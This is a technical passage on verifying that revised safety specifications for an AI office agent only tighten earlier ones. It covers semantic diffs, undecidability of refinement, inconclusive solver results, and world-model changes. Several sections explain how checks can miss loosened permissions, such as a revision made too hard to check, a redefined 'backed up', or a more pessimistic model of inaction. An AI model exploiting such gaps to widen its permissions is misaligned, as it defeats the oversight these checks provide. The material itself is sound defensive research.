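The check again permits whatever the old version does not mention, in this case changes to a variable it lacks. The remedy is to add `sent` to version 1 before the comparison, but no event that changes it. The new event then changes a variable that version 1 has, so it no longer refines skip and the check fails. Approvals can still be left out of version 1, because people give them, not the agent. Someone therefore has to go through the new events in each revision and decide which ones change variables that should be added to the old version. No proof obligation requires this review.

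## How does a semantic diff show what a revision newly allows?

A failed refinement check can stop at one counterexample, but someone who has to approve the revision needs to know what else it permits. A semantic diff collects the rest. Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe (2014), in *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing*, define it as the set of everything that one version allows and the other does not. If N and O are again the sets of behaviours that the new and old versions allow,

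diff(N, O) = {b : b ∈ N and b ∉ O}.

Each member of this set is a difference witness. The witnesses in diff(N, O) are the counterexamples to refinement, and those in diff(O, N) are the behaviours that the revision removes.

### Different texts with the same meaning

Some of the examples that Maoz and colleagues give are class diagrams, which show what kinds of object a program may contain and what links the objects may have. In one example, a company's diagram links employees to addresses. An engineer tidies it by adding an abstract class called Person, attaching the address to Person and making Employee a kind of Person. A text diff shows a new class, a moved link and a new relation between classes, but the semantic diff is empty in both directions. "Abstract" means that no object can be merely a Person, so every person in the model is still an employee. If Person were not abstract, the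 new diagram would also allow people who have addresses but don't work for the company, and the semantic diff would contain a witness.

A short edit can also change more than its author intended. In another example, engineers make Manager a kind of Employee so that managers can handle tasks. Since employees can have managers, the new diagram also allows a manager who manages herself. A text diff shows only the new relation between the two classes, but the semantic diff returns a self-managing manager as an example, and the engineers can ask someone who knows the business whether that makes sense.

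### Finding the shortest difference

Rules about the order of actions need a different kind of diagram. *ADDiff* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) presents a program that compares activity diagrams, which are flowcharts whose steps can branch and run in parallel. In its main example, a company adds a key card to its hiring procedure. The second version lets new employees join a project before they have the card, so some of them can't enter the building. The third version corrects the order. ADDiff returns a witness that only the second version allows, in which the project comes before the card. It finds no witness that only the third version allows, so the third version refines the second.

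The program translates each diagram into a finite-state machine. A state records the last action, the values of all variables and the position in each parallel branch. Some variables are inputs, such as whether the new employee is internal or external, and both machines start with the same inputs. The program then looks for a run of the first machine that the second can match, action by action, except for the last step. It keeps one shortest run for each combination of inputs. A failed match is always a real difference, because in these diagrams the current state and the next action determine the next state.

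Maoz and colleagues give two algorithms for the search. The concrete algorithm works forward from the starting states. It takes a pair of matching states, one from each machine, and checks whether the second machine can match every next step of the first. Each match adds a new pair to a queue, and a failure gives a witness. The algorithm checks shorter runs before longer ones, so the first failure for any combination of inputs gives a shortest witness.

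The symbolic algorithm works backward on sets of state pairs, which it stores as decision diagrams, much as Margrave stored access policies. It starts with all pairs of states that do not match. It then repeatedly adds every pair from which the first machine can take a step that leads to a pair already in the set, however the second machine responds. When the set stops growing, the algorithm checks whether it contains a pair of starting states. If it does, there is a difference, and the algorithm follows the saved sets forward to construct the witness.

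| Comparison | States in the two versions | Concrete algorithm | Symbolic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring procedure, versions 2 and 3 | 26 and 21 | 0.07 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| IBM business process with 39 nodes | 2,680 and 2,680 | 7.4 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Synthetic diagram with four parallel branches | 8,237 and 8,237 | 89 seconds | 8 seconds |

These times are for finding all the witnesses on an ordinary laptop of the period. The symbolic algorithm took less than four seconds on every real process from IBM, Nokia and a third company. It was slightly slower than the concrete algorithm on some small diagrams. IBM's library contained no earlier versions, so Maoz and colleagues made those changes themselves.

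Parallel branches are the most likely to lengthen these times. In the synthetic diagrams, going from one branch to four raised the number of states from 11 to 8,237. Rumpe, Stachon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tool-Assisted Conformance Checking to Reference Process Models* that the state machine grows exponentially because it has to cover every order in which parallel activities can occur. Similarly, the number of states that TLC had to visit grew with the number of files.

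A semantic diff gives reviewers a shorter and more relevant report. A structural diff of the diagrams for the second and fourth versions of the hiring procedure listed 23 additions and removals. ADDiff found three witnesses, two in one direction and one in the other, and highlighted their steps on the diagrams.

ADDiff also counts any action missing from the old diagram as a difference. It would therefore catch the revision that allowed the office agent to email files to outsiders, which Event-B's proof obligations did not catch. But it also treats a renamed action as new. Maoz and colleagues found such renamings in real diagrams and had to correct the names by hand.

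### Versions 1 and 3 in both directions

Versions 1 and 3 of the office specification are incomparable, meaning that each allows some behaviour the other does not. The diff with version 3 first contains "obtain approval, transfer 150 dollars", which only version 3 allows. The diff with version 1 first contains "back up a file, delete it without approval", which only version 1 allows.

The transfer is one of many witnesses in its direction. If the amount is an input, ADDiff returns a separate witness for each amount, so one changed rule produces 100 witnesses in whole dollars or 10,000 in cents. ADDiff leaves out longer behaviours that contain such a transfer. These would add infinitely many more witnesses.

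### Grouping the witnesses

Maoz and colleagues found that long lists of witnesses were of limited use in practice. *Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) groups the witnesses and shows one representative of each group. In its ticket office example, two versions of the booking process differ whenever a customer orders fewer than 12 tickets. The 12 possible order sizes, from 0 to 11, and the six possible sequences of three parallel steps produce 72 witnesses. Grouping these by their sequence of actions leaves six representatives, while grouping them by their actions in any sequence leaves one, with the note "fewer than 12 tickets".

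The program avoids listing all 72 by following the whole set of starting inputs forward together and splitting it only where different actions can come next. For class diagrams, it finds one witness, adds a condition that excludes all others with the same combination of classes, and searches again. In a case with three groups, the solver ran only four times, the last to confirm that there were no more groups.

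The same procedure works on the 10,000 transfers. Suppose that we group witnesses by the kind of action and by whether a person has approved it:

1. The solver looks for an action that version 3 allows and version 1 forbids, and returns an approved transfer of 150 dollars.
2. We exclude approved transfers and repeat the query. It is now unsatisfiable, so all the witnesses belong to one group.
3. We ask for the smallest and largest amounts in the group, which are 100.01 and 200 dollars.
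4. We ask whether any approved transfer between these amounts is not a witness. There is none, so the range has no gaps.

The reviewer then sees one entry, "approved, between 100 and 200 dollars", with the transfer of 150 dollars as its example. Without the fourth step, a group's label could be misleading. If version 1 had already allowed transfers of exactly 150 dollars, the group's smallest and largest amounts would not change, but the range would include a transfer that is not new.

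The choice of groups also matters. Suppose that version 3 contains a slip that raises the limit for unapproved transfers from 100 to 120 dollars. Grouping by action and approval now gives two entries:

| Group | Witnesses, in cents | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, over 100 and up to 200 dollars | 10,000 | 150 dollars with approval |
| Not approved, over 100 and up to 120 dollars | 2,000 | 110 dollars without approval |

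Grouping by action alone would put all 12,000 witnesses under "transfer, over 100 and up to 200 dollars". If the group's representative were an approved transfer, the reviewer would never see the mistake. The diff should therefore also group witnesses by approval, recipient and anything else the rules treat as important, even if this makes the list longer.

Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can lose information. A program can reconstruct every witness if the summary keeps each sequence of actions and its range of inputs, but not if the summary drops their order. Maoz and colleagues also chose not to describe all the differences in one formula, because engineers find concrete examples easier to understand. For a safety specification, it seems best to show both an example and the range of inputs.

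### Likelihood, harm and unfinished searches

Someone who knows the office has to rank the groups of witnesses, because the list doesn't show how likely or how harmful each witness is. The solver returns whatever satisfies the formula, whether or not the agent would ever do it. The number of witnesses doesn't measure their importance either. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the approved transfers by a hundred without adding any permission. A single witness in which the agent deletes the only copy of a file could matter more than all of those transfers.

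If the search had a limit, the list may also be incomplete. ADDiff covers runs of any length because its machines are finite, so an empty result proves that the revision allows nothing new. *CDDiff* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014), the program for class diagrams, searches only for collections of objects up to a chosen size, so its result for the diagram with the Person class is a proof only within that size. When Maoz and colleagues compared two versions of a library's diagram with a size limit of 5, the program found no witness in either direction. With a limit of 10, it found 20 in each direction before stopping, which showed that the versions were incomparable, although they had seemed equivalent. Doubling the limit typically made the search at least four times slower, which restricts how far the limit can be raised.

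The solver behind CDDiff has no defined order for its answers, so two filtered runs on the same pair of versions may show a reviewer different witnesses. A useful report would state the limit on the search and whether the search found every witness within that limit or stopped at a maximum number.

### Comparing architectures by running them

ADDiff requires every variable to have finitely many possible values. *Dynamic Symbolic Execution for Semantic Difference Analysis of Component and Connector Architectures* (Grahl, Rumpe and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction for systems made of components that exchange messages. Here, a witness is a sequence of inputs and outputs that is possible in the first architecture but not in the second.

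Dynamic symbolic execution runs a program on ordinary values and records the conditions that each run meets. Suppose that version 1's transfer rule is a program and that the first run transfers 50 dollars, which meets the condition a ≤ 100, where a is the amount. The tool negates the condition and uses an SMT solver to find an amount above 100, such as 150. The next run uses that amount and takes the other path. By repeating this, the tool can explore every path for a given number of inputs. It then gives each input sequence to the second architecture and compares the outputs. If the second architecture can make random choices, the tool tries them all before it reports a difference.

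Grahl and colleagues tested the method on a small voting system with four components, in which students choose between two courses. A revised version also accepts a vote for both courses at once and sometimes resets a counter to zero. The counters report their totals one step late, so no difference is visible until the third input.

| Number of inputs | Time | Solver calls | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
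| 1 | 5 seconds | 140 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 minutes | 2,380 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 minutes | 37,196 | 512 |
| 4 | 22,227 minutes (over 15 days) | not given | not given |

A search that stopped after two inputs would have missed the difference between the two versions. Like CDDiff, the method can miss differences that appear only beyond its search limit, and the running times are already too long to raise that limit much. Grahl and colleagues describe their method as sound, so its witnesses are real differences, but they say its main limitation is scaling.

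They also tried abandoning a path when the solver took too long. A limit of 10 milliseconds per query cut the time by 15% and lost 3% of the results, while a limit of 9 milliseconds cut it by 70% and lost 59%. The best limit depends on the model and the number of inputs, so these figures can't simply be reused. For a safety specification, any lost result might be the only evidence of a new permission. Such a limit is reasonable in a quick search for problems, but not in a check that passes a revision when it finds nothing.

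### How reviewers read counterexamples

Research on reviewers has mostly recorded their opinions of such tools. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) studied engineers at the car supplier Bosch who may have to interpret failed refinement checks. A model checker's raw output is a sequence of states with the value of every variable. The tool in the study also identifies which components and requirements are at fault and highlights the states and variables involved.

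In a survey of 41 engineers, Kaleeswaran and colleagues found that formal notation and inconsistencies between a requirement and its refinement were hard to understand. In a separate experiment, 13 engineers who knew formal methods saw both raw and explained counterexamples, and most said the explanation helped them understand the problem better and faster. This is a good reason to translate witnesses into the specification's terms, but the experiment had no control group.

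*Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (2022) comes closer to comparing witnesses with text diffs. Its tool annotates a text diff with a runtime value that occurs in only one of the two program versions. Eight developers rated the result, and six preferred it to a competing tool's output. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median usefulness rating was 3.3 among the four developers from industry and 2.3 among the four students. The study didn't ask them to accept or reject any changes, and no group worked with the text diff alone.

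Newer studies leave the same gap. In *CG-Diff* (2026), seven developers reviewed one change in GitHub's usual view and another in a view that follows function calls. The study examined how they made sense of the changes but did not measure how many problems they found. *Rasoi* (2026) tested diagrams of changes that AI coding agents had made, but each participant worked on a different project, so the study could not separate the diagrams' benefit from that of an ordinary diff.

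No published experiment appears to have compared how many unwanted permissions reviewers catch when one group has witnesses and another has only a text diff of the same revisions. Until someone runs one, reviewers should probably have both. Maoz and colleagues also intend semantic diffs to be used alongside text diffs.

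## When can no program decide whether the new version refines the old?

A search can find no differences between two versions because there are none or because it stopped too soon. Searching further often shows which is true. But in some specification languages, no program can determine this for every pair of versions, however long it runs.

### A reduction from the halting problem

Suppose that the old version has a single rule, which forbids the agent to sound an alarm. Take any computer program P and write this new version:

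- Run P, one instruction per step.
- If P halts, sound the alarm.

If P halts after n instructions, the new version allows a behaviour whose step n + 1 is the alarm, which the old version forbids. If P never halts, no behaviour of the new version contains the alarm. So the new version refines the old one exactly when P never halts, and a program that could decide refinement for every pair of versions could also decide whether any given program halts.

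Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When we run D on its own text, it does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong about D.

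A specification can cause this problem without containing a programming language. Lasota (2025), in *Lossy counter machines and timed automata*, describes machines whose only memory, apart from their place in a finite list of instructions, is a few counters. They can add one to a counter, subtract one from it or test whether it is zero. Two counters are enough to make halting undecidable. A specification that tracks two unlimited quantities, such as unanswered requests and stored files, could therefore make refinement undecidable too.

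The daily transfer limit doesn't have this problem, because a total that can't exceed 500 dollars has only 501 possible values in whole dollars. Every real computer also has finite memory, so in principle a program could visit all its states. But two 64-bit counters alone have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations of values, which is too many to visit in practice.

### Violations can be found, but passes cannot always be confirmed

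If both versions are safety properties, then whenever refinement fails, there is a finite log that the new version allows and the old one forbids. If a program can also test whether each version allows a given finite log, it can check all finite logs one by one until it finds such a counterexample. This search stops if there is a counterexample and otherwise runs forever, so violations of refinement are semi-decidable.

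In a language where refinement is undecidable, no program can confirm every true refinement. If one could, developers could run it alongside the search for counterexamples, which stops whenever refinement fails. One of the two would then always stop, making refinement decidable. A program can also list every possible proof in a system and check each one, so if every true refinement had a proof, this program would confirm them all. Any sound proof system for such a language must therefore miss some true refinements.

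A program also cannot always calculate how far to search for a counterexample. If it could compute a maximum length for the shortest counterexample to each pair of versions, it could decide refinement by searching up to that length.

A person can sometimes settle a case that the search never will. Suppose P starts with x = 0, repeatedly adds 2 and halts if x ever equals 7. The search tries longer and longer runs forever, but a person can use the invariant that x is always even to prove that P never halts. Other programs are harder to settle. If P halts only when it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, a pass would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

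If a specification has liveness clauses, a program may not be guaranteed even to find violations, because a counterexample may be infinite. In *A Theory of Timed Automata*, Alur and Dill prove that when specifications with deadlines are compared over infinite behaviours, neither passes nor violations are semi-decidable.

### Which languages allow a decision

Refinement is decidable in many specification languages, such as finite automata and linear temporal logic. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events occur, so it can't keep an unlimited count. Linear temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to simple yes-or-no statements. Checking refinement in either may take exponential time.

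Context-free languages can also describe nesting, such as a rule that each subtask must finish before the task that started it. *Verification for Timed Automata extended with Unbounded Discrete Data Structures* (2014) points out that no program can decide whether a nondeterministic automaton with one counter accepts every sequence. These automata describe some of the context-free languages. If the old version is such an automaton and the new version allows every sequence, the new version refines the old exactly when the automaton accepts every sequence, so no program can decide refinement in general. A program can decide refinement between visibly pushdown automata, in which each event determines whether the automaton adds an item to its stack or removes one. These automata can express the subtask rule if the log marks the start and end of every task.

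Refinement is even harder to check when the limits are probabilistic. *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2018) studies automata that assign a probability to each sequence w. Suppose two such automata compute O(w) and N(w), the greatest risks of a mistaken deletion that the old and new versions tolerate after the requests in w. The new version is at least as strict if N(w) ≤ O(w) for every w, but no program can decide this in general. Efficient algorithms can decide whether N(w) = O(w) for every w, so a program can always confirm that a rewrite left these limits unchanged.

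| How the versions are written | Can a program always decide refinement? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in a decidable theory | Yes, at a cost that depends on the theory; PSPACE-complete for AWS policies | Backes and colleagues |
| Finite automata | Yes; PSPACE-complete | *A Theory of Timed Automata* for the upper bound; textbook result for hardness |
| Linear temporal logic | Yes; PSPACE-complete | Textbook result |
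| Timed automata | No, but yes if the old version is deterministic or, for finite behaviours, has one clock | *A Theory of Timed Automata*; Lasota |
| Context-free languages | No, but yes for visibly pushdown automata | *Verification for Timed Automata extended with Unbounded Discrete Data Structures* |
| First-order specifications with arithmetic, including TLA+ with unlimited whole numbers | No | The halting reduction, with the two-counter machines that Lasota describes |
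| Probabilistic automata | No | Daviaud and colleagues |

A "no" in the table means that no program can decide refinement for every pair of versions written in that language. A solver may still decide it for most of the pairs that developers write.

### Why timed automata defeat the comparison

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same speed. Each step can reset some of the clocks to zero or require that they show certain values. One clock is enough to let the office agent delete a file only within an hour of approval. The approval resets the clock, and deletion is allowed while it shows at most one hour.

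The difficulty arises when the old version is nondeterministic, meaning that the same event at the same time can lead to different states. Such an automaton accepts a log if at least one series of choices succeeds. *A Theory of Timed Automata* gives an example that, adapted to the office, requires at least one pair of backups to be exactly one hour apart. The automaton can reset its clock at any backup and accept if another backup occurs when the clock shows one hour. It needs only one clock because only one choice has to succeed.

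The usual refinement check builds an automaton that recognises every log the old version forbids, then searches for one that the new version allows. Here the old version forbids logs in which no two backups are exactly an hour apart. To recognise them, an automaton would have to keep the time of every backup in the past hour. Backups can be arbitrarily close together, so there is no limit on their number, and no automaton with a fixed number of clocks can recognise these logs.

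This rules out one method, but perhaps another could work. Lasota proves that none can, by using logs to record the runs of a two-counter machine. Each hour of the log describes the machine at one moment. A marker on the hour gives its current instruction, the number of a events gives the first counter, and the number of b events gives the second. Here are two successive hours, with times chosen for illustration:

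| Marker | Times of a events | Times of b events | Counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| q at 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 2 and 3 |
| p at 1 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | 3 and 3 |

Each a or b in the first hour has a matching event exactly one hour later. The extra a at 1.5 shows that the machine added one to its first counter. The events for the counters fit into one hour, however large the counters become.

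Now let the old version accept every log except those that record a correct run ending in a halt. A timed automaton with two clocks can do this because it only has to find one mistake to accept a log. For example, if an *a* event lacks its required partner, the automaton can choose that event, reset a clock and check that no *a* occurs exactly one hour later.

If the new version allows every log, it refines the old version exactly when no log records a halting run, which is when the machine never halts. A program that could always compare timed automata could therefore solve the halting problem.

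If the old version has only one clock and behaviours are finite, a program can decide whether the new version refines it. According to Lasota, however, no primitive recursive function bounds the worst-case running time. These functions include even towers of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, whose height is the size of the input.

A much better solution is to make the old version deterministic, so that its state, the next event and the time determine the next state. An automaton can then describe everything the old version forbids, and the comparison is PSPACE-complete even if the new version is nondeterministic. Developers can test for determinism by checking that no two steps for the same event are ever possible at once. Repairing a version that fails this test is harder. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (2018) cites a proof by Finkel that no program can always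 tell whether a timed automaton has a deterministic equivalent. Since each new version becomes the old one at the next revision, developers should make every version deterministic from the start.

### How quickly a decidable comparison grows

Any finite automaton can be made deterministic, but the result may be enormous. Suppose a version accepts a session log only if the tenth event from the end is an approval. A nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states, one for waiting and ten for counting. At each approval it can keep waiting or start counting, and it accepts if the count is ten when the log ends.

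A deterministic automaton can't choose the right approval as it reads the log, because which one is right depends on when the log ends. It has to record which of the last ten events were approvals, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. No two of these states can be merged, because if two records differ in the event i places from the end, then after 10 − i more events that event is tenth from the end, and only one of the two logs is acceptable.

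| Position of the approval from the end | Nondeterministic states | Deterministic states |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 |

The comparison then covers pairs of states, one from each version. If the new version has 50 states, there are up to 51,200 pairs for position 10 and almost 54 billion for position 30. Changing one number in a rule can therefore turn a quick check into one that never finishes in practice.

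### What each way out gives up

The most reliable remedy is to restrict the language, as Cedar's designers did. In *Model Refinement (Extended)*, Smith and Nedunuri (2023) use such a restriction to generate a tighter version instead of checking one. In their example, the original version allows a door with a card reader to unlock when nobody has inserted a card. Their program strengthens the conditions on each action until the door unlocks only within a set time after someone inserts a card, so the new version refines the original by construction.

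The method runs fully automatically if the solver can decide the formulas involved and can remove phrases such as "there is" from them. For instance, the solver can replace "there is a payment of at least 1 dollar that keeps the total within 500" with "the total is at most 499". Any such restriction on the formulas makes some rules impossible to express. Developers can often limit a count, for example to 1,000 unanswered requests, but they must then decide what happens to the next request.

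A bounded search, like the one Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use in Agenra, allows the full language but does not check behaviours longer than its bound. In the alarm example, if P halts after a million instructions, the alarm sounds on the next step, so a search limited to a million steps misses it.

People can also supply what the search lacks. In *Automated Refinement Checking for Asynchronous Processes*, Alur, Grosu and Wang ask the user for a witness, which does the same job as a refinement mapping and means the program doesn't have to make the old version deterministic. Finding a witness takes expert time, and a poor choice can make a good revision fail the check. In one of their examples, the witness could leave a hidden variable unchanged after a visible one had changed, so the check returned a counterexample even though the refinement held. They solved this with an "eager"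 witness, which stays unchanged only when no other step is possible. They can generate it automatically, but it is still a heuristic.

Simulation, which matches one step at a time, is likewise sufficient for refinement but not necessary. *History-deterministic Timed Automata* (2023) treats it as a game in which one player chooses steps of the new version and the other must match them with steps of the old. A program can decide who wins this game for some timed automata whose inclusion problem is undecidable. Every revision that refines the old version passes this test if the old version is history-deterministic, meaning that the second player can always choose correctly from past events alone. The rule about two backups an hour apart is not history-deterministic, because the right backup to start from depends on what happens an hour later.

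Developers might also accept an approximate result. *On the Distance between Timed Automata* (2019) replaces each timed automaton with a deterministic one whose event times differ by at most a sixth of a time unit, and inclusion between the replacements is decidable. For probabilities, Daviaud and colleagues ask a program only to distinguish "some sequence exceeds one half by more than ε" from "no sequence exceeds one half". This is still undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable if the number of accepting runs grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the sequence. An algorithm can then ignore runs with many random choices, because together they contribute at most ε. A pass would still permit an excess of up to ε, so developers would have to decide beforehand how much additional risk is tolerable.

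### Reporting an inconclusive check

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, shows that a check that must accept or reject every program in finite time, before the program runs, can enforce only decidable properties. The same limit applies to refinement checks. If refinement is undecidable in the specification language, a check that can only return "passed" or "failed" must sometimes be wrong or run forever. The check needs other return values for the cases it can't settle, and each value calls for a different response.

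| Result | What it establishes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The new version allows nothing that the old one forbade | Accept it as a tightening |
| Failed | A specific behaviour is newly allowed | Ask a person about that behaviour |
| Nothing found up to k steps | Any counterexample has more than k steps | Raise k or look for an invariant |
| Unknown | The solver's method could not settle the query | Rewrite the query or use another method |
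| Timed out | The solver did not finish within its limit | Allow more time or simplify the revision |

Only the first result proves refinement. If an automatic release process treats the last three as passes, the most complicated revisions receive the least scrutiny. An author could also add a permission unnoticed by making the revision too hard to check. In the alarm example, the author would only need to choose a program that halts just after the search limit.

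Even if inconclusive results are rare, a widely used check will produce some. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* reports that, for 99.999% of the policies evaluated, Zelkova takes less than three seconds to determine whether the policy gives public access. If one in 100,000 of Zelkova's billion daily queries took longer, 10,000 queries a day would be slow. These figures are not about refinement, but they show why even a very reliable solver needs a rule for the remaining cases.

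A check with only two results should count inconclusive cases as failures. This is safe, but reviewers then cannot tell whether the check found a counterexample. It is better to report the exact result, with the time limit and any bound on the search.

### Refusing the revision or reviewing it

Refusing every revision whose check is inconclusive preserves the guarantee that each version refines the one before it. It also encourages authors to write rules that a solver can handle, for instance by splitting a large revision into several small ones. But a good revision may be delayed, and the old version might allow the agent to do something dangerous in the meantime.

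Human review avoids the delay, but the reviewer has no counterexample to examine and can't inspect every behaviour. An experienced reviewer may find an invariant that the program missed, and the check may then pass when repeated. Without such an invariant, approval is only a judgement that the new version is unlikely to permit anything the old one didn't, and it breaks the chain of proofs from one version to the next.

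If both versions contain only prohibitions, developers can handle an urgent revision more safely by enforcing the old and new versions together, so that the agent may take an action only if both allow it. The combination refines the old version whatever the new one prohibits. Hamlen and colleagues describe execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and intervene before a violation. In the alarm example, such a monitor would block the alarm if P ever halted, so nobody would have to predict whether it will. However, the agent may lose some abilities, and any permission that the revision was meant to add stays blocked.

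It therefore seems best to refuse unproved revisions by default, and to enforce the old and new versions jointly when a revision can't wait. Approval by review alone should be the exception, and the published record should list any version approved this way as unproved, with the name of the person who accepted it.

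## What if the world model changes along with the specification?

Version 1 of the office specification lets the agent delete a file only after backing it up. Suppose that the old world model counts a file as backed up when a copy exists at a second site, and a revised model counts it as backed up once the agent has scheduled a copy. Nobody edits version 1, but it now allows this behaviour:

1. The agent schedules a copy of the file for midnight.
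2. At noon, it deletes the file.
3. At midnight, the copying program finds nothing to copy.

Under the old model, version 1 forbids the second step because no copy exists at noon.

A text diff of the specification is empty. A solver can also miss the change. If both versions use the variable backedUp, the query for newly allowed deletions is backedUp ∧ ¬backedUp, which has no solution. Developers have to replace backedUp with its definition in each version before running the query. Let c be true when a copy exists at the second site, and s when the agent has scheduled one. The query becomes s ∧ ¬c, and the deletion at noon is a solution. The reverse query, c ∧ ¬s, has a solution only if a copy can exist that the agent never scheduled, such as one a person made by hand. In that case the two versions are incomparable.

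Widening a definition loosens rules that allow an action only when the term applies, such as "delete only if backed up", and tightens rules that restrict whatever the term covers, such as "never edit a backed-up file". One new definition can do both, so a reviewer has to look at every clause that uses the term.

### Probabilistic limits under two models

Dalrymple and colleagues define a safety specification as a function ψ(π, m), which gives a value between 0 and 1 to each policy π under each world model m. A policy determines an agent's next action from everything the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose that the value is the yearly probability of serious harm and the limit is 0.1%. Under the old model, a policy has a value of 0.2% and breaks the limit, but under a revised model the same policy has a value of 0.08% and passes.

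A plan can also pass because the developers have become more certain. Dalrymple and colleagues let a world model return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and a cautious verifier uses the worst of them. If the old model put the risk between 0.05% and 0.2%, and more data narrows this to between 0.05% and 0.08%, the plan can pass a limit it failed before, although the best case hasn't changed.

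Limits that compare a plan with inaction are even more sensitive to the model. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme run by the British research agency ARIA, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Suppose that a plan may add at most 0.1 percentage points:

| Invented yearly risk | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent carries out the plan | 0.20% | 0.20% |
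| If the agent does nothing | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Added by the plan | 0.15 points: forbidden | 0.05 points: allowed |

The new model allows the plan only because it is more pessimistic about inaction.

### Four combinations of specification and model

When a revision changes both the specification and the model, the old and new versions can be combined in four ways. Suppose the developers also lower the limit from 0.1% to 0.09%. The table shows the verdict on the first plan, which was rated at 0.2% under the old model.

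| | Old model (0.2%) | New model (0.08%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old specification (limit 0.1%)** | forbids | allows |
| **New specification (limit 0.09%)** | forbids | allows |

Comparing cells within a column isolates the change in the rules, because the model stays the same. Here the new specification refines the old one in both columns, since a lower limit is stricter under any model. Comparing cells within a row isolates the change in the model, and in both rows the plan becomes allowed under the new model. To find out whether the revision as a whole allows anything new, developers have to compare the top left cell with the bottom right. In this example, they could truthfully announce that they had lowered the limit even though the revision permits a plan that was forbidden before.

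The two columns can also differ. Suppose a revision replaces "delete only if a copy exists" with "delete only if the file is archived". If archiving always makes a copy first under the old model, the edit tightens the rule. If the new model describes archiving software that makes the copy later, the same edit loosens it. The world model acts like the assumption E in the query E ∧ New ∧ ¬Old, so an edit that passes under the old model can fail under the new one.

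Because refinement is transitive, the whole revision passes if the model change passes under the old specification and the rule change passes under the new model. It can also pass when one of these checks fails. If the developers redefine "backed up" as "scheduled" but add a rule that a copy must exist at the second site, the new rule makes up for the weaker definition. The failure under the old specification then matters only if someone deploys the new model before the new rule, which could easily happen in a staged release.

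### Comparing plans instead of outcomes

Until now, refinement has mostly compared sets of behaviours. This comparison can give the wrong answer when the world model changes. Suppose that a rule requires every file to survive the week, and a plan keeps the only copy of a file on the office server. The old model predicts that either the disk works and the file survives, or the disk fails and the file is lost. The second outcome breaks the rule, so the old version forbids the plan. The new model omits disk failures.

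A check that compares acceptable behaviours will pass, because the new version's only acceptable behaviour is the one in which the disk works, and the old version accepts that behaviour too. But the new version allows a plan that the old one forbade. The agent chooses its plan but not whether the disk fails, so developers should compare the plans each version allows after the world model changes.

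When a rule requires every predicted outcome to be acceptable, a plan that failed under the old world model cannot pass under the new one if the new model still predicts every outcome that the old one did. Developers can prove that it does by establishing a simulation relation between the two models. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for models that overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. Improving such a model often means removing outcomes that cannot really happen, and plans that failed because of those outcomes may then pass.

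### Models with different vocabularies

All these comparisons assume that both versions describe the same kind of thing. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) starts from a fixed "universe of behaviors" and treats every property as a subset of it. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) compares two sets of runs only after giving them the same variables. If only the new model has a variable for the office's temperature, a program can add it to the old runs by extending each one with every possible temperature.

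This doesn't help when the models describe the same facts differently. Suppose the old model records where each copy is, while the new one records only how many copies a storage provider keeps. In the new model, "a copy exists at a second site" is neither true nor false in a state with three copies. The developers could translate it as "the provider keeps at least two copies", but this assumes that the provider spreads its copies across sites, which is false if they are all in one building. A careless translation can also make the check pass trivially, as some refinement mappings in TLA+ do.

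Developers can sometimes avoid the translation by comparing plans. A plan, or policy in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues, depends only on observations and actions. If both models use the same observations and actions, developers can compare which plans each version allows, even if the models describe the world's states in different terms. However, they can only compare the old specification under the old model with the new specification under the new model. Applying the old specification to the new model would still require a translation, so developers could find a newly allowed plan without being able to tell whether it was allowed because the specification changed or because the model did.

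If the actions or observations differ as well and nobody can supply a translation, the two versions cannot be compared. The developers should then publish a new specification without claiming that it refines the old one.

### Why a better model may allow more

Suppose the estimate of 0.2% came from a period when the copying program often crashed, and the developers have since replaced the program. The new estimate of 0.08% may then be correct, in which case the old limit was forbidding a plan for no good reason. But if the new estimate is wrong and the true risk is 0.3%, the revision permits a dangerous plan. The check returns the same counterexample in both cases because it compares what the two versions allow and uses no information about the office.

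The developers need evidence to settle the matter, and it is hard to obtain for rare harms. If the true yearly risk were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no harm in n years of operation would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% only after 2,995 years, or about three years in each of 1,000 offices. The old version also forbids the plan, so nobody should carry it out to collect this evidence. The developers would have to estimate the risk from its parts, such as how often the copying program fails.

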